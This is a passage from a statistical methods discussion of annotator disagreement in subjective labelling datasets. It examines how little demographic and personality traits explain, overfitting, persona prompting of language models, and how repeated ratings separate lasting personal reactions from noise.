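Held-out accuracy is a more practical measure than the explained share because it shows whether the traits improve predictions for new people. Suppose the traits would explain 30% of annotator variance if we knew their true coefficients. Estimating 188 coefficients from 291 people would add so much error that predictions for new people would be worse than giving everyone the overall mean, with an average squared error of about 0.41 instead of 0.20. If ten numerical traits carried the same information, the error would be about 0.15, a quarter lower than with no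 traits. A shorter list of traits, or a method that shrinks weak coefficients, can therefore be much more useful than the full questionnaire. Piepho's correction fixes the estimate of explained variance but doesn't make the coefficients more accurate.

### The same problem in other datasets

Hu and Collier's 2024 paper incidentally shows that marginal R-squared can rise when the traits and questions stay the same but there are far fewer ratings to fit. To save money on language model experiments, they drew samples of 600 instances from four of the datasets and recalculated R-squared on each sample. Marginal R-squared rose from 0.106 in the full data to 0.20 in the sample for CTDP, with 15 traits, and from 0.014 to 0.03 for politeness in POPQUORN. It stayed at 0.09 in EPIC and fell from 0.045 to 0.03 in annWithAttitudes, for which they used only three traits.

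For POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, the earlier standard errors imply that annotators account for about 24% of the variance left after items, or about 0.16 of the total variance. The reported V_f is 0.029, but with 16 coefficients and 262 people, chance would add about 0.011, which leaves 0.018. Dividing 0.018 by 0.16 suggests that the traits explain about a tenth of the differences between annotators. They explain less if the model used more than 16 coefficients, which is likely because Hu and Collier list occupation among the traits for POPQUORN's politeness ratings.

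In an older study of film clips, *Modelling the Influence of Personality and Culture on Affect and Enjoyment*, Guntuku, Lin and colleagues already compared traits with the right benchmark. They asked 114 students in Singapore and London to watch up to 12 clips and rate their emotions. They fitted a model with the clip and video quality as predictors, then added five personality traits and six cultural traits. Finally, they replaced the traits with an intercept for each participant to estimate the most that human factors could explain.

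For positive emotions, the traits lowered the mean squared residual from 0.630 to 0.618, and the participant intercepts lowered it to 0.405. The traits therefore achieved 5.6% of the intercepts' improvement, compared with 13.6% for negative emotions and 9.3% for enjoyment. These figures would be much smaller as shares of all the variance, although the abstract describes those for positive and negative emotions as shares of the variance in emotion.

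If each of the 114 participants were assigned eleven random numbers, those numbers would be expected to explain 11/113, or about 10%, of the variance between participants. The traits explain less than that for positive emotion and enjoyment, and only slightly more for negative emotion. Guntuku and colleagues nevertheless conclude that personality and culture play a key role in predicting negative emotion. The strong results for agreeableness and neuroticism are also less certain than they look, because the tests treated the 1,232 ratings as the sample rather than the 114 participants. Those two traits may well matter, but the study had too few people to show how much.

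### Single traits

If all the traits together explain perhaps 30% of the differences between annotators, each one will usually explain very little. A common measure for a single trait is partial eta-squared, which divides the variance due to the trait by the sum of that variance and the residual variance. The largest value for any trait in iNews is 0.010.

For arousal, where the residual is 0.683, a partial eta-squared of 0.010 corresponds to about 0.007 of the total variance, or 4% of the annotator share. Someone one standard deviation above average on that trait would rate posts about 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale. Annotators' baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.61 points, so the strongest single trait helps little in predicting a particular person's baseline.

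Even 0.010 is hard to distinguish from chance. If none of the 47 traits had any effect and they were unrelated to one another, the largest partial eta-squared would typically be about 0.006 with one coefficient per trait, or 0.012 with four coefficients. The traits could still matter jointly, as the shuffling estimate suggests. If the explained variance of 0.056 were spread evenly over the 47 traits, each would explain about 0.001, which is far too small to measure in 291 people.

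In their 2024 paper, Hu and Collier measured single traits by removing one at a time and recording the drop in R-squared. These are the largest drops in each dataset:

| Dataset | Trait | Drop in R² |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, irony | Country of residence | 0.027 |
| CTDP, toxicity | Race | 0.024 |
| POPQUORN, politeness | Age | 0.019 |
| annWithAttitudes, toxicity | Gender | 0.018 |

The drop for age in POPQUORN is larger than the 0.014 that all the traits together explain in the full politeness data, so these values almost certainly come from the samples of 600 and include the same overfitting. A trait with many categories, such as country of residence or age group, also has more coefficients, which makes its drop larger by chance. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing questions for a new questionnaire.

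### What richer trait sets have added

Several later projects have asked annotators about personality or values as well as demographics, on the reasonable assumption that these traits are closer to what drives a reaction. For *Persona-E2* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues had 36 people complete two personality questionnaires and then name the emotion they felt on reading each of 3,111 events, which produced almost 112,000 labels. They grouped the annotators by personality and found that people agreed more with members of their own group than with people in other groups. They take this as evidence that personality structures the disagreement.

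The size of the groups could explain much of the pattern. Yang and colleagues measured agreement by the share of votes that went to a group's most common answer. In a group of three, that share is at least a third, and two people agreeing by chance raise it to two-thirds. When they divided the annotators into six groups, the group of three had 61% agreement, the groups of four to seven had between 55% and 58%, and the group of eleven had 49%, about the same as all 36 people together. They did equalise group sizes when comparing insiders with outsiders, and the gap between the two remained positive with other numbers of groups and other methods of forming them. But insiders' own votes helped determine their group's most common answer, so they naturally tend to agree with it more. Shuffling the personality scores among the 36 people would show how large a gap arises from grouping alone. The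 sample of personalities would still be small, because all 112,000 labels come from those 36 people.

To avoid overfitting, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) trained models on half of the annotators and tested them on the other half. Giving the models everything known about an annotator's demographics generally improved predictions only slightly, and not significantly. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation helped a great deal. One of the datasets was a subset of CTDP with 18 persona variables, including some attitudes and habits. These traits helped little with new annotators, even though CTDP had the highest marginal R-squared of the ten sets of labels in 2024. Examples of an annotator's own ratings, by contrast, significantly improved predictions on all four of the larger datasets.

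*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether what people choose to say about themselves helps predict their judgments. It uses personal statements by users of a Reddit forum where people judge whether a poster behaved badly. The statements were sorted into demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships, then used to predict each user's verdicts. No category did better than sampling from all of a user's comments without filtering. In one comparison, the best accuracy was 71.4%, using the five comments most similar to the new situation. About 70% of verdicts are in the poster's favour, so always predicting that verdict would be right almost as often.

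The results are similar when a language model, rather than a regression, uses the traits. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removes the average answer to each question before measuring accuracy, and finds that models given full personas recover 4.4% of the remaining human variance, compared with a reference level of 61.2%.

Combinations of traits could explain variance that the traits don't explain separately. Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it only adds up separate effects. In the MHS hate speech data, Maurer and colleagues found that older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. A model with only separate effects for age and ideology would miss most of this difference because the two patterns offset each other when averaged over both groups.

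Interactions between traits and features of the item can also explain variation beyond the annotator share. In POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found that the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Age therefore helps explain why two people disagree more about one comment than another, which in iNews would be part of the residual. In D3CODE, they fitted separate models to two halves of the annotators. Roughly 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between an annotator's traits and particular kinds of words, such as slurs, but only about half of all the surviving effects appeared in both halves.

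Looking for such combinations makes overfitting worse. The 47 traits in iNews form 1,081 pairs, almost four for each of the 291 annotators, even before adding features of the posts. With so few annotators, a researcher can only test a few combinations chosen in advance or use a prior that removes most of them.

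## Predicting the labels of known and new annotators

Researchers may want to predict the ratings of known annotators, who have already rated other items, or of new annotators, who have rated nothing. A model can estimate a known annotator's baseline from their earlier ratings, but for a new annotator it has at most their answers to a questionnaire. A method can therefore work well for known annotators and fail for new ones, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless we know which group it describes.

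### What a model can predict for a newcomer

Suppose Eve, who is 66, joins Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev but has not rated anything yet. Her shrinkage fraction is then zero, and so is her estimated intercept. A model with only random intercepts therefore predicts the post's mean for Eve, as it would for any newcomer. For the hospital strike post, that is about 4.5. If the model also includes age, with a mean of 46 and a coefficient of 0.02 per year, it predicts 4.5 + 0.02 × 20 = 4.9.

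In lme4, `predict` stops with an error when it meets an unknown annotator code. The last argument here tells it to use an intercept of zero instead:

```
predict(model, newdata = eve, allow.new.levels = TRUE)
```

Traits can improve such predictions only slightly in iNews. If arousal ratings have a standard deviation of 1.42, as in the pilot study, and other people have rated the post often enough for its intercept to be known, the prediction error for a newcomer has a standard deviation of 1.32 points. Traits that explain 30% of the differences in baselines would lower it to 1.28, if their true coefficients were known. Even knowing the person's baseline exactly would lower it only to 1.17, because most of the error comes from the residual.

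### Splitting by rating, by item and by annotator

An analyst tests a model by setting some data aside and predicting it from the rest. The choice of held-out data determines which task the test measures. The last column below shows the largest share of arousal variance in iNews that the intercepts could explain if they were known exactly.

| Split | New in the test data | Maximum from intercepts |
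|---|---|---|
| By rating | Nothing | 0.317 |
| By item | The posts | 0.186 |
| By annotator | The people | 0.131 |
| By item and annotator | Both | 0 |

A split by rating holds out random rows of the data. The same annotator's other ratings stay in the training data, and so do other people's ratings of the same post. This tests how well a model can fill gaps in an existing dataset. A split by item holds out all the ratings of certain posts, which suits a filter that serves existing users but has to judge new posts. A split by annotator holds out everything certain people rated. It is the right test for a model meant to simulate people who never took part.

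Splitting by both annotator and post is the hardest test, but it discards data. If an analyst holds out a fifth of the annotators and a fifth of the posts, 64% of the ratings remain for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% pair a training annotator with a test post or a test annotator with a training post, so they belong in neither set.

Covariates can add to these maximums when the post or the annotator is new. Topic explains about 0.065 of the variance for new posts, and traits perhaps 0.056 for new people. But in a split by rating or by item, traits can also seem useful when the model hasn't learned how they relate to ratings. Probably no two iNews annotators have identical answers, so a flexible model can use the answers to identify each person and learn their baseline.

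In 2020, Gantt and colleagues tested their neural networks for sentence judgements on both familiar and new annotators, and showed how much this split matters. A score of 1 is again the best a model can get without knowing who the annotator is.

| Model | Random split | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, no annotator terms | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Categories, random intercepts | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Categories, random slopes | 1.17 | 0.42 |
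| Slider, no annotator terms | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Slider, random intercepts | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| Slider, random slopes | 1.42 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of random effect raised scores above 1 for known annotators. For new annotators, the networks used the average of the estimated population, as a linear model does when it sets Eve's intercept to zero. Random slopes then did worst, while random intercepts lost their advantage on the categorical data and, on the slider data, scored below the model that ignored annotators.

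In principle, the average annotator should be a safe guess for a new annotator. Gantt and colleagues also tried averaging over the whole range of possible annotators, and the results did not differ. Their model probably estimated the annotator population poorly, particularly with random slopes, which gave every annotator their own final layers of the network. A system that predicts labels for both known and new annotators may do better with a separate model for the new ones.

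### How many ratings a questionnaire is worth

A few ratings can quickly turn a newcomer into a known annotator. If the item intercepts are known, the share of baseline variance that n ratings recover is the same fraction that determines shrinkage, nτ²/(nτ² + σ²). If the posts are also new, differences between them add to the noise, and ω² joins σ² in the denominator. With the iNews shares of 0.186 for annotators, 0.131 for items and 0.683 for the residual, this gives:

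| Ratings per person | Share recovered, known posts | Share recovered, new posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

We can turn the formula around to find how many ratings match a questionnaire that explains a share R of the differences in baselines:

n = R/(1 − R) × σ²/τ²

For R = 0.30, this is 0.43 × 3.67 = 1.6 ratings with known posts, or 1.9 with new ones, so about two ratings are as informative as the whole iNews questionnaire. The rough 95% interval for the explained share, 10% to 45%, corresponds to a range of half a rating to about four. If the traits explained 82% of the differences, as the published R-squared values at first seem to imply, matching the questionnaire would take 17 to 20 ratings.

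Ratings are also quick to collect. Hu and Collier report that annotating approximately 50 posts took around 45 minutes, or less than a minute per post, even with several questions about each. A questionnaire makes more sense when its answers already exist, or when they will be used for many tasks, since arousal ratings, for example, reveal a person's baseline for arousal but not necessarily for offensiveness.

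If traits explain 30% of the differences between annotators, adding them to three ratings of known posts would raise the recovered share from 0.45 to 0.55. With 32 ratings, adding them would raise it only from 0.897 to 0.901.

### The iNews calibration items

iNews offers a rough check on this calculation. Adding annotators' answers to the three standard texts raised the persona model's marginal R-squared from 0.152 to 0.193. If traits leave 0.130 of the annotator variance unexplained, the formula predicts that three ratings should recover 3 × 0.130/(3 × 0.130 + 0.683), or 36% of it. That would add 0.047 to marginal R-squared, close to the actual rise of 0.041.

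The agreement may be partly luck. The new marginal R-squared of 0.193 is larger than the annotator share of 0.186, which is another sign of overfitting. A model with the calibration answers and no traits would be a cleaner test. If the formula is right, that model's marginal R-squared should be about 0.45 × 0.186 = 0.08. The three texts also came from a standard set used in emotion research, and people's reactions to them may not match their reactions to news.

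### Training on traits or on identifiers

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison of traits with past ratings. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict each person's rating of each text. One version was given only the text. Others were also given the annotator's traits (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both. They trained each version 30 times to separate real differences from random variation between runs.

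In the split by item, adding the four traits improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the annotator's ID number instead improved them much more, and adding the traits to the ID made no substantial difference. An ID like 72 doesn't describe a person, so the model must have learned how annotator 72 rates from that person's other ratings.

In the split by annotator, the gains from traits were negligible. To find out why traits had helped in the split by item, Orlikowski and colleagues compared two groups of annotators in that split. Some had a combination of traits that nobody else shared, such as the offensiveness data's only Asian man aged 40–44 with a graduate degree. Others had a common profile, such as the 17 white women in their fifties with college degrees. Traits helped mostly with the unique profiles and gave no consistent gain for the common ones, because the model had used them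 to identify individual annotators.

This is good evidence that the apparent benefit of traits came from recognising individuals, but weaker evidence that traits have no effect. For offensiveness, the annotator split left 183 people for training, and demographics probably explain only about a tenth of the differences in annotators' baselines in that dataset, so the improvement for new annotators would be hard to see even with perfect coefficients. The sentiment data had 1,036 people for training and gave the same result, but all its annotators were over 50, which removes most of the variation in age.

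Orlikowski and colleagues also discuss a conflicting 2023 result from Fleisig and colleagues, in which traits improved predictions while identifiers did worse than text alone. They suggest that the datasets or model designs may explain the difference.

Other researchers have used annotators' past labels too. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Kanclerz and colleagues that a model given even a few labels per person, on highly controversial texts, can significantly outperform a general model. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which one team put examples of each annotator's past labels in a language model's prompt. Another team first trained its model on more than 40 datasets with high disagreement, then fine-tuned it with examples from individual annotators and their demographics.

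### Describing a person in a prompt

Persona prompting skips the training and asks a language model to answer as a person described in the prompt would. Hu and Collier (2024) tested this with six large models on their four samples of 600 ratings. Personas brought modest gains on average, helping some models and hurting others. GPT-4 was the best model overall, but its R-squared fell slightly with personas on three of the four datasets.

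Part of the gain from personas probably did not come from information about individual annotators. On the CTDP toxicity data, personas reduced the average error by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, yet R-squared fell by 0.01. Hu and Collier calculated R-squared by regressing human ratings on the model's predictions, so shifting all the predictions by the same amount changes the average error but not R-squared. The personas therefore seem to have corrected the overall level of the models' predictions without helping the models tell annotators apart. Giving the model another annotator's persona would test this. If the improvement remains, it does not come from information about the individual.

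Personas worked better when people's traits explained more of the variance in their answers. On questions from a US election survey, one 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variance that a regression on the same traits could explain. Personas had little effect when the regression explained less than a tenth of the variance, as is the case for most labelling datasets.

The iNews experiments used richer personas and newer models. Hu and Collier picked 30 annotators, kept 32 of each person's ratings as possible examples, and tested seven models on the remaining 579 ratings. Without examples, adding the persona improved exact accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons across models and input types. GPT-4o with text descriptions of the posts was an exception, falling from 31.4% to 27.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only model they also tested with examples, gave these accuracies with text input:

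| Examples of the person's ratings | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 32.1% |
| 8 | 35.1% | 36.1% |
| 16 | 39.7% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 44.4% |

By interpolation, the model needed about ten examples to match its accuracy with the persona alone, compared with two ratings in the calculation above. The model may have used small numbers of examples badly, since adding four examples when it already had the persona made it less accurate. The persona may also have corrected the general level of the model's predictions, as in the 2024 experiments.

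The gain at 32 examples, from 42.1% to 44.4%, is more surprising, because by then the model should be able to infer almost everything about the person's baseline from their ratings. The persona could help in another way, for instance by telling the model how a left-wing reader might react to a political story. But the difference is only 13 of the 579 ratings. It would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 44 predictions had switched between right and wrong, which seems unlikely with such different prompts. Personas improved exact accuracy at every number of examples, with both text and images, although these comparisons all used the same 30 people.

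### Newer models and longer descriptions

A much longer questionnaire has not solved the problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies and compared each participant's answers with the model's predictions.

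| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random guessing, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random guesses score fairly high. The correlation is more useful because it measures how well the predictions distinguish between people answering the same question. The long description raised the correlation to 0.197, but that corresponds to only about 4% of the variance. For comparison, knowing every iNews annotator's baseline exactly would give a correlation of about 0.46 for a single post.

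Work from 2026 gives little reason to expect newer models to do much better with short descriptions. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and four smaller models to predict which of seven emotions readers would feel, using events on which each personality group had a fairly clear reaction. GPT-5.1's first choice was right 29% of the time without personality scores, 27% with them, and 31% with both the scores and step-by-step reasoning. These percentages appear to come from 100 events, so the differences amount to only a few events. The right emotion was among its top two choices 56% of the time with personality scores and 49% without them.

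Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the available traits with five open models on five tasks. Agreement with annotators usually peaked at one to three traits and fell when the prompt included them all. On toxicity, for example, Mistral's agreement score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits. The comparison somewhat favours short descriptions, because eight traits form 28 pairs but only one full set, and the best of 28 scores will be high partly by chance. Chance cannot fully explain the pattern, because there are 70 sets of four, yet agreement usually peaked at fewer traits. But it does make the best combinations a poor guide to which traits to use elsewhere.

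*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of traits matters, and calls this one of the few consistent findings about persona prompting. In experiments that included GPT-5.2, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that persona prompting gave the most variable results of the prompting methods and was frequently the worst. It sometimes moved predictions systematically in the wrong direction.

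Stronger models than GPT-5.2 now exist, and they may make better use of combinations of traits or of long personal histories, but they cannot recover information that the description does not contain.

### Group averages and individual views

A model that predicts a group's average perfectly could still be wrong about most of the group's members. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that a subgroup's mean is fundamentally easier to predict than an individual's judgement, which may explain why studies of persona prompting disagree.

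POPQUORN shows how little a group difference can reveal about a person. Suppose annotators over 60 rate comments 0.27 points higher on average, as the published tables suggest. With an annotator variance of 0.32, a randomly chosen person over 60 would have a higher baseline than a randomly chosen younger person about 63% of the time. If each rated one comment, and ratings could take any value, the older person's rating would be higher only about 57% of the time.

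Groups with the same average rating can also differ in how much their members disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example from POPQUORN in which four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. The men answered 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women answered 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the women disagreed far more. When Llama 70B received a prompt describing a woman, it put an 84% probability on 1, "not offensive at all". That prediction would misrepresent half of these women, including the one who found the comment very offensive.

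Occhipinti and colleagues compared the predictions of 23 open models with the full spread of ratings in each demographic group. When the models were given no description of the annotator, their predictions were closest to the ratings of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a description tended to move predictions towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The researchers also checked whether these differences could arise because some groups had fewer raters per text. Given these results, a project that uses personas to represent people missing from its annotator pool could represent them less accurately than it would without personas.

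A prediction for an individual new annotator needs a wide range to reflect its uncertainty. With the standard deviation of 1.28 points calculated above for iNews, a prediction of 4.5 would have a 95% range from about 2 to 7 on a 1-to-7 scale.

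## Separating personal reactions from noise, and how many ratings a label needs

Most of the uncertainty in such a prediction comes from the residual, but some of the residual may persist across repeated ratings. In the four-by-four grid, with one rating per cell, Cara's reaction to the football defeat and Ben's slip both left a residual of +2. Only Cara's reaction would be likely to recur next week, so a better model could learn to predict it.

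### Rating the same item twice

To separate the two, the annotators have to rate some items again. Suppose Cara gives the football defeat another 5 and Ben gives the strike a 3. Her deviation has lasted and his has disappeared. The model, leaving out persona covariates for brevity, becomes

yᵢⱼₜ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

where t numbers the occasions, c is annotator i's lasting reaction to item j, and e is the noise on one occasion. Their variances are γ² (gamma squared) for lasting reactions and ν² (nu squared) for noise. With one rating per pair, only the sum σ² = γ² + ν² is visible. The extra subscript comes from survey research. Chew and colleagues give the example of asking someone twice how much television they watched last week. If the true answer is three hours and the person says two and then four, the gap is measurement error.

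Two ratings of one item by the same person share every term except e, so their average squared difference is 2ν². The residual variance of iNews arousal is about 1.38 squared points. If annotators rated some posts again and the average squared difference were 1.4, the noise variance would be 0.7, and about half of the residual would be lasting reactions. In lme4, the new term is an intercept for each combination of annotator and item:

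```
rating ~ session + (1 | item) + (1 | annotator) +
         (1 | annotator:item) + (1 | annotator:session)
```

If no annotator rates the same post twice, lme4 stops with an error, because there are as many annotator-post combinations as ratings. But a few repeats are enough to estimate the noise. If the noise is roughly normal, d repeated pairs estimate its variance with a standard error of about √(2/d) times the true variance. That is 29% for 24 repeats and 8% for 291, which iNews would get if each annotator rated just one post twice.

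### Memory, mood and a changed view of the task

Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it. The two ratings then differ too little, and the model's estimate of lasting reactions includes some of the noise. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) had students rate 200 photographs and told them only afterwards that they would rate all the photographs again, so the students had no reason to memorise their answers.

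A longer gap between the first and repeat labels also helps. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the gap grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. Its own experiment used a two-week gap. Many of the language papers it reviewed had collected the repeat labels in the same session as the first.

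Waiting too long causes the opposite problem, because people change their minds and the model counts the change as noise. This is a particular risk with news, because a post about a close race reads differently once the result is known. The iNews posts, for example, date from before, during and after the 2024 UK election campaign. A person's mood can also shift all of their ratings in one session. The `annotator:session` term captures this shift if each session includes several items.

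Annotators may also come to understand the task differently. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored some texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's did with their own first scores. Something they had in common must have changed between the rounds, perhaps their idea of what the scale meant. The choice of texts exaggerates the improvement in their agreement. Many texts were chosen because their first scores differed widely, and some of those differences would have been chance errors that a second round would not reproduce. A project measuring noise should therefore choose the repeated items at random.

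### Private and shared taste

Psychologists who study faces have used repeated ratings for years to find out how far beauty is in the eye of the beholder. Hönekopp (2006) had people rate the attractiveness of the same faces twice, a week apart, and summarised the results with a beholder index. Its simpler version divides private taste by private and shared taste together:

beholder index = γ² / (γ² + ω²)

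where ω² is the item variance. A second version adds the annotator variance τ² to both the top and the bottom. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, explain why two versions are useful. A person with a high baseline may really find everyone attractive, or may only use the scale differently, and repeated ratings cannot tell which because both habits last.

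*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) reports that Hönekopp found shared taste accounted for about 33% of the variance and private taste for 26%, or 45% with baselines included. The simpler index in his first experiment was 0.49, so the two kinds of taste mattered about equally.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to compare faces with abstract art. They asked 95 women to rate 100 artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, and to do so again a week later. These are the variance shares for the half of the women who rated by their own taste:

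| Source | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Annotators | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Annotator by item | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Session effects | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

With only one session, the artwork data would have looked much like iNews arousal, with about 16% of the variance from items, 13% from annotators and 69% from the residual, compared with 13%, 19% and 68% in iNews. The second session showed that two-thirds of the artwork residual was lasting taste. If the iNews residual split the same way, lasting reactions would make up about 46% of the total variance and noise about 22%. This split is only an illustration, since liking a painting may be more stable than feeling stirred by a headline. Still, it shows that a large residual need not mean careless annotators.

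Correlations give a rougher version of the same split. Kramer and colleagues found that ratings of how dominant unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.37 between two people and at 0.62 between one person's two rounds. Both correlations reflect how the faces differ in general, but the second also reflects that person's lasting reactions. The difference of 0.25 therefore estimates the share of variation due to lasting reactions, and the remaining 0.38 is noise. For ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.87, so lasting reactions explain little of the variation.

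By this calculation, private taste is 0.25/0.62, or 40%, of the stable variation in dominance ratings. The beholder index for the same ratings is higher, at 55%. One likely reason is that some people use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. This difference adds to the annotator-by-item variance without lowering correlations, so that variance can include habits of scale use as well as taste. Each trait had only ten raters, and the second round followed the first after at most a short break, so memory may have raised the 0.62.

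The balance between shared and private impressions depends heavily on the question. In Lavan and Sutherland's first experiment, about 30 people rated each of eight characteristics for 84 voices. Shared impressions outweighed private ones for gender, age and health, and the two were similar for attractiveness, dominance, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness. Albohn and colleagues report a wider gap between characteristics in their own data on 120 faces, where shared impressions made up about 60% of the reliable variance for masculinity and femininity but less than 4% for trustworthiness. Researchers therefore can't assume that the split for one kind of label applies to another.

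### How often text annotators repeat their own labels

Language researchers rarely ask annotators to label the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. In their own experiment, 16 people labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then did so again two weeks later.

| Task | Same label as another person | Same label as before |
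|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

When labelling offensive language, people disagreed with themselves only slightly less often than with each other (25.6% versus 31.7%). For yes-or-no labels, the rate of disagreement equals the average squared difference, so dividing the first rate by the second gives the share of disagreement that is noise, here 81%. In the ratings by Leder and colleagues, the equivalent share is only 27% for artworks and 34% for faces, counting differences in people's baselines as disagreement.

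Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found similar consistency for hate speech. They had 22 German speakers fluent in English label 96 texts in both languages, in rounds two to eight weeks apart. The annotators repeated their own label 74.5% of the time and agreed with one another 64.2% of the time, so noise was about 71% of the disagreement.

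These percentages partly reflect the yes-or-no format. Someone who finds a comment borderline may switch from "not hateful" to "hateful" after a tiny change of feeling that would hardly move a seven-point rating. If we assume that underlying reactions follow a bell curve and that the two labels are equally common, the same agreement rates imply that noise is about 67% of the disagreement over offensive language and 53% for hate speech. The offensive-language texts were also harder than usual, because the researchers had picked ones on which earlier annotators disagreed. Even so, noise seems to be a larger part of the disagreement in these tasks than in ratings of art or faces.

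An average consistency score can hide one annotator's errors. In the hate speech study, individual self-agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Guessing at random both times would give about 50%, so the annotator with 20.0% probably confused the two answer options, whose order the researchers had varied. Repeating items can catch this kind of error even in annotators who pass every attention check, as this one did.

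A majority vote is more stable than its individual votes. When the same 22 people voted again, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of items. But their majority label matched the dataset's original labels, which came from other annotators, for only 71.7%. Repeating a vote with the same panel averages out noise but keeps the panel's lasting reactions, so the result is weak evidence of how another panel would vote.

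Some tasks produce more consistent answers. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Of 24 repeated ratings on each of three questions, 16 to 19 were identical to the first rating and none differed by more than one point.

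Even someone who knows the categories well can apply them inconsistently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the plot, three times over several months. The expert had designed the labels, yet agreement on them between rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on where the segments began was higher, at 0.47 to 0.73.

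Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues hoped to learn why people disagree about a text by comparing how well annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. If each person is consistent but people differ, the text should be subjective, and if people also contradict themselves, it should be ambiguous. Two researchers then judged which texts were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their judgements did not predict either kind of agreement. They also had trouble agreeing with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. With 16 annotators, the agreement scores for any single text were imprecise. Repeated ratings can show how much of a dataset's disagreement is noise, but classifying individual texts takes much more data.

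### Traits that matter only for some items

Recorded traits can explain part of the lasting reactions if the model combines them with features of the item, as in the interaction between age and hateful words that Maurer and colleagues found in POPQUORN. An asterisk tells lme4 to include the interaction:

```
rating ~ age * hateful + (1 + hateful | annotator) + (1 | item)
```

By contrast, the interaction between age and political ideology in the MHS hate speech data can explain only people's baselines, because neither trait changes from comment to comment.

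Other interactions in the study link gender with the names of people such as Trump, education with words expressing uncertainty, and ideology with words such as "disaster". In D3CODE, women tended to rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic. These effects are plausible, but each probably explains little. If an interaction added 0.2 points when both the trait and the feature were one standard deviation above average, it would explain 0.2², or 0.04, squared points, which is 3% of the residual variance of iNews arousal.

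Random slopes matter here for the same reason that annotator intercepts matter when testing a trait on its own. If people react differently to hateful words for unrecorded reasons, a model without random slopes counts each comment as independent evidence about age and underestimates the uncertainty. Maurer and colleagues could not fit random slopes, so some of their interactions may be less certain than they appear.

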